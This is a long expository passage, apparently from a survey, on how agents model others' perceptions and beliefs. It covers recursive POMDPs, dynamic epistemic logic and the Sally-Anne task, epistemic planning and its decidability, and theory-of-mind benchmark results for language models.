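Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. A player who listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one turn left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the player is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. A lone player who hears two growls from the left is 97% sure the tiger is on the left.

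With two players, the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. Each player may also hear the other's door creak, with 90% accuracy. Suppose the other player opens a door on a fifth of turns, and the listener hears a creak along with the second growl. The listener is then just under 90% sure where the tiger is and should not open a door. A player that treats the other as background noise assumes the same one-fifth chance every turn. A player that models the other can work out that the other has probably heard two growls as well and is about to open a door.

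The third step of the update leads to an endless regress if Bob's beliefs include beliefs about the learner's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. With M models at each level, a level-l agent must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, so a level-3 agent with ten models at each level must solve about a thousand. Solving even one POMDP exactly is very hard when the number of turns is limited, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP when it is unlimited.

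The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If an agent considers ten models for each of four other agents, there are 10,000 combinations of models for every physical state. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that an earlier method found good plans for one agent among four others in problems without special structure.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation to polynomial time by predicting the other agent as if it could see the whole state. This works well when the other agent's senses are good. But it assumes what the other agent can observe, which is what our learner has to find out. The model that failed to predict belief ratings in the food-truck experiments also assumed this.

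Cutting off the regress at a fixed level also leaves an agent vulnerable to anyone who reasons one level deeper. If Anne is at level 1 and Bob is at level 2, Bob can predict Anne, but she may not be able to predict him. Adding levels doesn't solve this, because a perfect agent would have to model another agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve for every case.

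### Two players who cannot predict each other

Unlimited reasoning would not make other agents predictable. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) begins with a game in which two players each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. Anne wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they don't. The prizes are snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. To predict well, a player only has to forecast the probability that the other will play heads.

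Suppose at first that Anne and Bob think only about today's game. If Anne's forecast makes one side even slightly better for her, she plays it for certain. If Bob predicts well, he foresees this and plays the opposite, which makes her forecast wrong. So both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

But a rational player chooses at random only when the two options are exactly equally good. If p is Bob's forecast of the probability that Anne plays heads, this requires

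p·u(buy cone) + (1 − p)·u(eat chips) = p·u(drink coke) + (1 − p)·u(buy shake)

where u is how much he values each outcome. After ten days there are only finitely many possible histories, so there are only finitely many forecasts he could have reached. His tastes, however, could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they fit one of those forecasts exactly is zero.

Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who also care about the future. The players know how payoffs are distributed but not each other's actual payoffs, they see every past action, and they always choose what is best given their forecasts. Their learning method and initial beliefs can be anything compatible with what they know. In some games of this kind, at least one player will never learn to predict the other. According to the published abstract, some forecast is also substantially wrong for a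 positive fraction of the time.

This seems to contradict an earlier theorem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. John Nachbar argued from 1997 onward that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anne and Bob each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Given those beliefs, each almost always has a best choice and plays it for certain. That choice changes from one day to the next, so neither is using a strategy that the other considers possible.

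Foster and Young point out that, despite these results, an onlooker may still be able to predict averages. In games like matching pennies, if each player forecasts from the other's past frequencies, play approaches the equilibrium frequencies, although neither player can predict the next move. The proof of these results also assumes perfect rationality, so it does not cover players who pick at random between two nearly equal options, as people often do.

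The results are also less discouraging for a learner who wants to know what others can observe, because a forecast of Bob's next move can change that move but not what he can see from his chair. However, the learner's main evidence about what Bob sees is often his behaviour, which a forecast can change.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

A learner can give more weight to acts that would leave a liar worse off. Suppose Bob says he saw the coin land. The learner can offer him a bet in which he wins 1 if he names the right face and loses 2 otherwise. He gains 1 if he saw it but loses 0.5 on average if he is bluffing, so a bluffer should refuse unless being believed is worth more than 0.5 to him.

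Even a small cost of lying can help the learner. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies speakers who have both a free channel and one on which misreporting is costly. Blume and colleagues describe a later result of Kartik's that, under a technical condition, only the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's outcomes remain as the cost of misreporting shrinks toward zero. This removes the outcome in which the learner ignores everything Bob says.

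Some evidence can be withheld but not faked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of such evidence with models in which agents can lie freely. Suppose everyone knows that Bob has a photo of his roof. If he doesn't show it, the learner will assume that the damage is slight. Owners with worse damage will then show their photos, which lowers the average damage among those who don't, and so on until nearly everyone shows theirs. This argument fails if Bob might not have a photo, because the learner can't tell whether he is withholding one. So the learner first needs to know what Bob has observed.

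Comparing witnesses helps if they are independent. Suppose three people each report a coin flip correctly 80% of the time, and all say "heads". The probability of heads is 98.5% if they make mistakes independently, but only 80% if they agreed on a story beforehand. Questioning them separately makes it harder for them to coordinate, as does asking about details they had no reason to prepare.

The learner can also vary what there is to see, for example by tossing a coin ten times and asking Bob to call each result. Bob can easily pretend to know less than he does, but he can't keep pretending to know more. If he were only guessing, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling all ten tosses correctly, so doing it is strong evidence that he knows the results. Ten wrong calls would be equally strong evidence, so to hide what he sees he has to guess at random. If the learner rewards each correct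 call, guessing at random loses him half the rewards on average.

Success alone doesn't show how he knows, since he may be watching in the mirror or someone may be signalling to him. To find out, the learner can cover the mirror on half of the tosses, chosen at random, without telling him which. If he is right nearly every time when the mirror is uncovered and about half the time when it is covered, he has been watching in the mirror.

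## Using the learned model to attribute beliefs and plan

A learner that knows what others can see can work out what they believe before they act. The standard test is the Sally-Anne task, which goes back to a 1983 study of children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where Sally thinks the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children under four generally say the box, where the marble is.

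### The story as four updates

*Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) models the story as a sequence of product updates. In Bolander's first attempt, the event model for Anne's move had two events: moving the marble from the basket to the box, and a "skip" in which nothing happens. Sally's arrow led from the move to the skip. This gives the right answer, but only because Bolander wrote Sally's absence into the model by hand. If we shorten the story so that Sally never leaves, then under the same event model she still believes the marble is in the basket, although she has just watched Anne move it.

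His solution was the edge-conditioned event model described earlier, which this paper introduced. A book chapter with the same title followed in 2018. In this model, each possible world also records who sees whom. Sally's arrow from the move event leads back to the move event if "Sally sees Anne" is true, and to the skip event if it is false.

| Step | Does Sally see Anne afterward? | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is |
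|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | No | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble | No | Box | Basket |
| Sally returns | Yes | Box | Basket |

Before the third step there is one world, w, in which the marble is in the basket and neither Sally nor Anne sees the other. The update produces two worlds. In (w, move), which is the real world, the marble is in the box. In (w, skip), it is still in the basket. Anne's arrow from the real world leads back to it. Sally doesn't see Anne, so her arrow leads to (w, skip), and she believes the marble is in the basket. Sally's return changes who sees whom in both worlds but doesn't move the marble.

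To find a second-order belief, we follow two arrows instead of one. For where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, we follow Anne's arrow from the real world back to itself, then Sally's to (w, skip), where the marble is in the basket. Anne is therefore right about Sally. For where Sally thinks Anne thinks the marble is, we follow Sally's arrow to (w, skip), and Anne's arrow stays there. Sally therefore wrongly thinks that Anne thinks the marble is in the basket.

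This calculation uses the learned pattern of observation only for the value of "Sally sees Anne" at the moment Anne moves the marble. The rest comes from the story and the definition of product update.

### Sally at the window

Now suppose that Sally watches the move through a window, and neither Anne nor the learner notices her. The learner will again enter "no" for whether Sally saw the move and predict that she will go to the basket, but she goes to the box. If the learner is certain that she couldn't see the move, it has to explain her choice some other way. Its mistake about what she saw can then lead it to a wrong conclusion about what she wants, such as that she wanted something else from the box.

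The corrected entry has to be "yes" in the real world but "no" in the only world Anne considers possible, because Anne doesn't know that Sally is watching. Anne then thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, as in the version of this story by Buckingham and colleagues. Bolander works through the same pattern with John, who peeks through a window while Mary moves a bar of chocolate.

The table compares the correct answers with those of two mistaken learners.

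| Question | Correct answer | Learner that misses Sally at the window | Learner that assumes Anne knows Sally is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | Box | Basket (wrong) | Box |
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks it is? | Box | Basket (wrong) | Box |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | Basket | Basket | Box (wrong) |
| Where does Sally think Anne thinks Sally thinks it is? | Basket | Basket | Box (wrong) |

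Each mistaken learner gets half of the answers right, so a short test could easily pass either of them.

A learner can also be right that Sally saw nothing and still predict the wrong behaviour. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) describes a version of the Sally-Anne task in which it is common knowledge that Anne might move the marble while Sally is out. Sally then returns unsure where the marble is, and may ask instead of walking straight to the basket.

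### A robot that keeps track of beliefs

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) used this logic on a humanoid robot called Pepper. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. They could move the cubes and enter or leave the room in any order. At any point, someone could ask the robot where a cube was, where one person thought it was, or where one person thought the other thought it was.

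The robot got its facts from two depth cameras on tripods, one aimed at the table and the other at the people. Software recognised faces and body positions, and printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. When a person's hand came close enough to a cube, the robot recorded that the person had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared at the opening of a box, the robot recorded that the person had put it inside.

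Dissing and Bolander wrote the rule for who sees whom by hand. Under this rule, all the people the cameras are tracking see each other. When someone drops out of the cameras' view, that person and the people still in the room stop seeing each other. The robot also treats each such change as public. The rule does not depend on where people are looking.

This rule would fail with Sally at the window. The robot would treat her as absent if the cameras didn't detect her, and would otherwise assume that she and Anne saw each other. These are the two mistakes in the table. The logic can represent the situation correctly, because "Sally sees Anne" and "Anne sees Sally" are separate facts, but the rule always changes them together. A learned observation function could replace the rule without any change to the rest of the system.

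In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know the robot acted out first-order tasks in pairs. The robot correctly identified their false beliefs in all 25 runs. In most runs, however, it missed at least one action, usually because a cube moved too fast for the camera to read its marker, and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat the action. Outside an experiment, nobody would know to repeat the missed action, and every later answer about that cube could be wrong. The 25 successes are therefore better evidence for the robot's reasoning than for the robot as a whole.

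The second-order task was new, and involved three people and a red cube in box 1:

1. A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B both end up correctly believing that the cube is in box 2. But A never saw B move it, and knows that B didn't see A's move, so A thinks B believes the cube is in box 1. B makes the same mistake about A. The robot answered correctly, although nobody had programmed it for this task. Dissing and Bolander designed the task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot.

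The robot could also use its model to help people. When someone came for a cube, the robot told them where to find it if they had a false belief about its location, and said nothing if they already knew. It also treated a hand reaching for a box as a sign that the person wanted something they believed was inside.

People supplied the rule for who sees whom, the markers, the list of possible actions, the rules for recognising those actions, and the link between reaching and wanting. The system assumes the robot itself is never wrong. It also can't handle tasks in which people lie or recover from false beliefs. Those tasks would need models that rank possibilities by plausibility.

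### Planning what others will know

Epistemic planning handles tasks that take more steps than telling someone where a cube is. A planner starts with a model of what the agents know, event models for the available actions, and a goal that may concern knowledge as well as facts. It searches for a sequence of actions whose product updates lead to a model in which the goal holds.

In Bolander's 2017 introduction to the field, a father wants to collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office and have the wrapped present at home without her knowing that he has it. Anyone in the same place will see him wrap it, so he has to wrap it at the post office if his daughter is at home, but can do it in either place if she is out.

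A plan to tell one person and not another depends on observation in the same way. Suppose that Anne has looked at a coin and seen heads. Bob has bet on heads. He and Carol know that Anne has looked, but can't see the coin themselves. Anne's goal is

K_Bob heads ∧ ¬K_Carol heads

She can say it aloud, whisper it to Bob, or send Carol on an errand. Everyone knows that Anne will mention the result to Bob only if he has won.

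A planner that tries the shortest plans first rejects saying aloud that the coin shows heads, because Carol would hear. It also rejects the errand alone, because Bob would learn nothing from it. The remaining one-step plan is the whisper. If the planner treats Carol as oblivious, the event model has two events: a whisper, whose precondition is that the coin shows heads, and a skip. The update leaves three worlds: (H, whisper), (H, skip) and (T, skip). Bob's arrow from the real world, (H, whisper), leads back to it, so he knows that the coin shows heads. Carol's arrows from the real world lead to (H, skip) and (T, skip), so she doesn't know. The goal holds, so the planner returns the whisper as its plan.

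But Carol, at the next desk, sees Anne lean over and whisper. She can't hear the words, so she is a partial observer. Her arrow from the whisper now leads back to the whisper, because she can tell it apart from nothing happening. The whisper happens only in the world where the coin shows heads, so Carol knows that it shows heads, and the plan has failed.

She would have learned less if Anne had been just as ready to whisper bad news.

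| What Carol notices | Does Bob know it is heads? | Does Carol know it is heads? | Does Carol know that Bob knows the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| A whisper that could be about heads or tails | Yes | No | Yes |
| A whisper that can only mean heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plan in the second row meets Anne's goal, but it would fail if she also wanted to hide that Bob had been told. Carol is a partial observer in both of the last two rows, so whether the whisper is safe depends on both her label and what she thinks Anne might be whispering.

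Anne could find the problem before she acts by re-simulating the plan with Carol as a partial observer. The goal fails, so she knows that the plan depends on Carol noticing nothing. To check this, she can look at which way Carol is facing, or lean over to borrow Bob's pen and see whether Carol looks up. Looking up would show that Carol is not oblivious, but not looking up would be weaker evidence that she is, because she may have noticed without reacting. Sending Carol on the errand before telling Bob would be safer, provided that the errand itself gives nothing away.

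The same check takes little compute for longer plans. Each bystander has two other possible labels at each step, so a plan with five steps and three bystanders needs 30 reruns to test every label one at a time. This won't catch plans that fail only when two labels are wrong together.

A plan can also rely on other agents to do their part without prior agreement. *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander, 2023) gives the example of a post office employee who knows that the father wants the present and doesn't know where it is, and who can therefore volunteer the information. The paper defines such a plan as one where the first agent knows that its action is possible and that the second agent will then know the same about the next step, and so on until the goal. If the second agent doesn't observe the first action, it may never learn that it should act.

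### Which planning problems a program can settle

With one agent and a fixed list of facts, there are only finitely many states of knowledge, and a planner can search them all. Adding a second agent makes the number infinite, because each agent can have knowledge about the other's knowledge to any depth. In the example of the generals who communicate by messenger, the model starts with two worlds and gains another with each message that gets through, without limit.

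Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that a program can always decide whether a plan exists when there is one agent, but that no program can decide every case when there are several. With several agents, a search will find a plan if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. Later work showed that no program can decide every case even with just two agents and actions that change only what the agents know.

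One way to restore decidability is to limit the depth of action preconditions, which is the number of levels of knowledge they nest. "The coin shows heads" has depth 0, "Bob knows that the coin shows heads" has depth 1, and "Anne knows that Bob knows that the coin shows heads" has depth 2.

| Deepest precondition allowed | Can actions change facts? | Can a program always decide whether a plan exists? |
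|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes, with a polynomial amount of memory |
| 0 | Yes | Yes, but the known time limit is a tower of exponentials that grows with the depth of the goal |
| 1 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No |

The third row was an open problem until *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled it. The proof uses a puzzle that no program can solve in every case. Each block in the puzzle has one string of digits on top and another on the bottom, and the goal is to determine whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on top and bottom. For example, the blocks 0 over 01 and 10 over 0, placed in that order, spell 010 on both top and bottom.

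Achilleos turns each puzzle into a planning problem. The first actions in a plan add blocks, which the model stores as two chains of worlds, and the later actions remove matching digits from the ends of the chains. A plan reaches the goal exactly when both chains can be removed completely, so a program that could decide whether a plan exists could also solve the puzzle. The result holds for two or more agents. With a single agent, this kind of planning is decidable if the agent always knows what it doesn't know.

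Planning with the actions in the Sally-Anne task is decidable, because their conditions concern only plain facts such as who sees whom. Asking a question falls outside this decidable class. In Bolander's event model for a phone call to the post office, for example, the answer "yes" has the precondition that the employee knows the present is there, which has depth 1. Many problems that involve questions are still easy to solve, but no single procedure can settle all of them.

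Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, restrict the agents' knowledge instead of the actions. They require that

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ

If i knows that j knows something, then j knows that i knows it. This rule limits the size of the models, so the search is finite. The planner accepts only plans that keep to the rule throughout. The rule suits a close team that acts and communicates openly, but it excludes the case of the generals, because when the first message arrives, B knows that A knows about the attack, but A doesn't know that B knows. Burigana and colleagues also prove that planning is decidable for the part of mA∗ that deals with knowledge rather than belief, which had been an open problem.

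If the goal contains only a few nested statements about what agents know, a program can replace each with an ordinary fact. *EnactToM* (2026) does this for a task in which agent 0 must come to know that agent 1 knows a bowl is on a table. The nested statement becomes a single fact that a message can make true, and the plan can include at most two messages. An ordinary planner can then check that the task has a solution.

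### Bounded depth and learned guidance

A planner can also limit how deeply it reasons. In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) set a bound b. After each action, the planner replaces its model with the smallest one that agrees with it on every statement up to depth b. After 100 successful messages, the generals' model has 102 worlds in a row. A planner with a bound of 3 needs at most four of them, the real world and those within three steps of it.

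Any plan that this method finds is a real solution. It may miss plans that need deeper reasoning, so the planner starts with a low bound and raises it whenever the search fails. It will then find a plan eventually if one exists, but if none exists, it may go on forever. Bolander's 2023 slides give a bound that is always enough:

b = c·u + o

where c is the greatest depth of any precondition, u is the length of the plan and o is the depth of the goal. For Anne's whisper, c is 0 and o is 1, so a bound of 1 is enough, and it would still be enough for a plan with a hundred such steps. A plan with ten questions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2 may need a bound of 12.

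Each extra level adds another exponential to the worst-case time. A bound of b levels gives a tower of b + 1 exponentials, so even a bound of 1 allows growth on the scale of 2^(2^n). If the bound and the numbers of agents and facts stay fixed, however, the time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

Most planners still search these models with little guidance about which actions look promising. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani trained a neural network to estimate how many steps a given model is from the goal (*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, 2025). The network takes the model's worlds and arrows as a graph, and the planner first explores the models with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The table compares this method with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, on problems from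 the same families as the training data. The averages leave out extreme values and cover only problems that both methods solved.

| | Learned guidance | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 |
| Average number of models explored | 64 | 242 |
| Average time | 1.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Average plan length | 7 steps | 6 steps |

The network cut the search by almost three quarters but saved no time, because evaluating each model took longer. It also solved slightly fewer problems. A network trained on two families of problems and tested more widely reduced the average number of models explored from 389 to 288, but took about three times as long as breadth-first search. It solved 64 of a set of 75 problems, while the best of four hand-made methods solved 62. Briglia and colleagues attribute much of the delay to evaluating models one at a time instead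 of in batches, which should be possible to fix.

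## Testing whether a system tracks what others perceive and believe

A system that answers "the basket" in the Sally-Anne task may have worked out that Sally didn't see Anne move the marble and still believes it is where she left it, or it may just be naming the first place mentioned in the story. A second story, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, distinguishes these possibilities.

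| What the system does | Answer if Sally leaves | Answer if Sally stays |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what Sally saw | Basket | Box |
| Names the first place | Basket | Basket (wrong) |
| Names the place where the marble really is | Box (wrong) | Box |

Some language models have shown a pattern much like the one in the second row. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces figures for a reworded version of the ToMi test, on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A test with only false-belief questions would have missed this failure.

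Two mistakes can also produce a correct answer. A system might wrongly conclude that Sally saw the move through an open door, then fail to update her belief, and still answer "the basket". A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed either. A system that says "the box" may have misjudged what Sally saw, or may have judged it correctly and failed to infer what she believes.

Three separate tests can locate the mistake. The second and third supply the correct result of the step before, so an early error can't spoil a later score:

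1. **Perception:** who perceived each event in the story?
2. **Belief:** given a correct list of who perceived what, where does Sally think the marble is?
3. **Action:** given that Sally wants the marble and thinks it is in the basket, where will she go?

Many tests skip the first step, which is tracking what others perceive. *CogToM* (2026) compares existing tests by the abilities they cover, and classifies three popular ones, ToMi, FANToM and Hi-ToM, as testing beliefs but not perception.

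### Good at who saw what, poor at what follows

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separated the first two steps for language models. It used two existing datasets, ToMi, which has short stories about people who enter rooms, leave them and move objects, and FANToM, which has conversations that people leave and rejoin. It added a list of who perceived each sentence or remark, creating Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM. Percept-ToMi has 600 questions, split equally between true and false beliefs and between first-order and second-order beliefs.

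In the perception test, eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, had to list who perceived each sentence. Average accuracy was 0.781 on Percept-ToMi and 0.926 on Percept-FANToM. For most models, accuracy was similar whether or not the story involved a false belief.

In the belief test, the researchers gave the models the correct lists and asked the original questions. The lists should have made the questions easy, but Claude 3 Sonnet answered 97% of the true-belief questions on ToMi correctly and only 38% of the false-belief ones. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on false-belief questions with the lists (72%) than without them (78%).

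The models did far better after a simple program deleted every sentence describing something the character in question had not perceived. The table gives accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions.

| Model | Correct lists, whole story | Correct lists, unperceived sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 98% |
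| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble ignoring facts the character didn't know. That seems right, but the second column doesn't show that the models could infer beliefs. The program did that step for them by removing everything that made the character's belief differ from the facts, which left an ordinary question about where an object is. Deletion also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on true beliefs from 85% to 66%.

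The perception scores are also less impressive than they look. They measure accuracy on each sentence or remark, but a single mistake can be enough to get a belief wrong. If a model is right about each remark with probability 0.926, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all the remarks in a ten-remark conversation right only 46% of the time. The small improvement from perfect lists is better evidence that the second step was weak.

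### What newer models get right

Those models are now far behind the best. GPT-5 has no trouble with simple false beliefs. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested it on a task that measures how much knowing an object's true location distorts a judgment about somebody else's belief. GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look where she believed the object was at about 100%, and the chance that she would look in its true location at 0%. GPT-4o was much less consistent.

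Longer stories and nested beliefs are harder. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested four newer models on Hi-ToM, whose questions go up to four levels deep, and on FANToM. They compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with their own method, RecToM. To find where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, RecToM does the following:

1. It turns the story into a sequence of events and the states they lead to.
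2. It keeps what Anne observed and fills each gap with what she last believed.
3. Starting from Anne's version of the story, it keeps what Sally would observe and fills the gaps in the same way.
4. It reads off where the marble is at the end of this last version.

The language model interprets the sentences and judges who observed what, while an ordinary program does much of the bookkeeping.

| Model | Hi-ToM, step by step | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FANToM, step by step | FANToM, RecToM |
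|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 100% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 98.5% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.5% | 100% | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% | 99.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% |

We can't compare these FANToM figures directly with the 2024 ones. Lei and colleagues scored each question separately, whereas Jung and colleagues gave a model credit only if it correctly answered five kinds of question about the same fact.

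The third step starts from Anne's version of events, so the order of the names matters. This fixes the flaw in Sulc's rule for nested beliefs. RecToM could therefore handle the case where Sally is hiding, but it would need a rule that lets Anne be in the room without noticing Sally, because its rule for Hi-ToM gives anyone in a room the complete state.

When a program handles most of the belief step, the remaining errors are mostly about who observed what. In FANToM, for example, the models sometimes treated a person who joined for the end of a conversation as if they had heard all of it. Lei and colleagues also take the rules of observation from each test's description, whereas our learner has to find them.

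Tracking what others perceive is harder still when the system has to work from images. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,172 questions about a simulated home. The model sees what one agent sees and has to reason about another agent. In one example, the first agent has seen four books and the second has seen only two of them. When the second asks for "the book on the table", the model has to consider which books that agent knows about.

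The three groups of questions cover perception, belief and action. When the researchers gave the models an exact record of the physical facts, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%, which eliminated about two thirds of the errors. The models still had difficulty with uncertain beliefs, with reasoning about space and time, and with coordination. In a smaller study of planning, the models could correctly answer questions about what another agent knew, but often failed to use that information when they had to coordinate.

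### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Language models usually write out their reasoning, so a tester can check the reasoning as well as the answer. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) checks it against dynamic epistemic logic. It treats each sentence of a story as an event model and uses product update to calculate the correct belief after that sentence.

Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples in the style of Hi-ToM and had GPT-4o-mini write a belief trace for each, recording what the character believes after every sentence. A logic program marked each step right or wrong, and they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. When a small language model answers a new question, it generates many traces (up to 1,024), the verifier scores them, and the system selects the answer with the highest total score.

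Using the verifier raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 75.1% to 84.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 47.4% to 81.0%. Taking the most common answer without the verifier didn't help. The verifier also raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on human-written stories, from 84.4% to 89.4%.

Wu and colleagues argue that a correct final answer could be a guess, and that only a correct trace shows sound reasoning. Yet they report scores for final answers and don't give the share of winning traces that were right throughout. This seems to matter, because in a version where the verifier also guided each step, Qwen3 8B got 95% of the fourth-order questions right but only 80% of the questions about where the object really was, which should be the easiest for a system that followed the story. One possible explanation is that the answer to a deeply nested question is often an early location, because somebody in the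 chain left early, so a system can do well by favouring early locations.

### Beliefs that change

A learner may need to know what Bob believed yesterday as well as what he believes now, for instance to explain something he did before he changed his mind. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces a test of this called DToM-Track, with 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations in which somebody changes their mind at a planned moment. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice.

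Six models had to identify what the speaker believed before and after the change, and when the change happened. They averaged 63.9% on the later belief and 67.5% on the timing, but only 27.7% on the earlier belief, where guessing would score 25%. They did better than that on standard false-belief questions about the same conversations (44.7%).

Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% on questions about earlier beliefs, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It was therefore probably choosing the new belief, rather than forgetting the earlier one and guessing. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in people, but they did not test people on the same questions. Their best model was Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may not apply to current models.

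Changing a belief also requires good enough evidence. In *MuSeToM* (2026), Chan, Chung and colleagues describe Noor, who thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almond, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton may have nothing to do with her drink. Their test has 2,415 such written cases, with cues for six senses.

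The best model correctly judged whether the belief should change in 86% of cases, compared with 94% for three graduate students. But even that model was 46 percentage points better at accepting good evidence than at rejecting evidence that was relevant but too weak. Chan and colleagues also paired cases that shared a story and sense but differed in whether the evidence was good or weak. The models got both cases right in 26.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin. The models tested did not include the leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

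These results show a gap in the three-step scheme, since a system can be right that Noor saw the carton and still be wrong about what she concludes from it. The test's yes-or-no format is a little crude, though. Seeing the carton should make Noor somewhat less sure about the oat milk, so asking for probabilities would be fairer.

### When the test changes the answer

If all three questions are asked in one conversation, the first can affect the answer to the last. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, using pictures of numbered blocks on a table. A figure called the director faces the model from the far side of the table, and a screen hides the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the expected choice is the largest block that the director can see.

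Six GPT models chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, when the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see. Without that question, five of the six chose it in at most 7% of replies. With the question, the models had usually listed the visible blocks correctly just before choosing. A tester who saw only the replies to the prompt with the question would conclude that the models understood the director's view but couldn't use it.

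Guo and colleagues think the question leads a model to interpret "the largest block" as the largest one in its own view. When they added that the director didn't know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but chose the wrong block. Even when the prompt included the question but not this addition, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT model they tested, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies.

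The effect went the other way in an earlier study with a similar design, where asking about the director's view raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. Testers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that the question always helps or always hurts. Guo and colleagues recommend running every action question both with and without the perception question.

### Familiar stories and transparent boxes

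Many tests are variations on a few famous experiments. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) survey these tests in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and find that the stories in early ones were made by filling in templates, while language models or people wrote the later ones. Published tests may have been in models' training data. De Haan and colleagues saw models write that a problem was "a classic example of a false belief test" while solving it. Recognising the problem is harmless if the model still follows the story, but it also lets the model give the usual answer without following the story.

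The stories also tend to make it easy to work out who perceives what. In ToMi, everybody in a room perceives everything that happens there. Jung and colleagues assumed that a person in a FANToM conversation perceives every remark between joining and saying goodbye. Their perception test therefore mostly measures whether a system can keep track of who comes and goes. It can't show whether the system knows that people need light to see, or that they miss things when they aren't paying attention.

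Small changes to a story can show whether a model is following it. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would think the bag contained chocolate.

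De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, in case newer models had seen Ullman's. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models handled most of the alterations well, but they scored zero when a container was transparent or when an object was on top of something instead of inside it. The only exception was GPT-5, which got half marks for the transparent containers.

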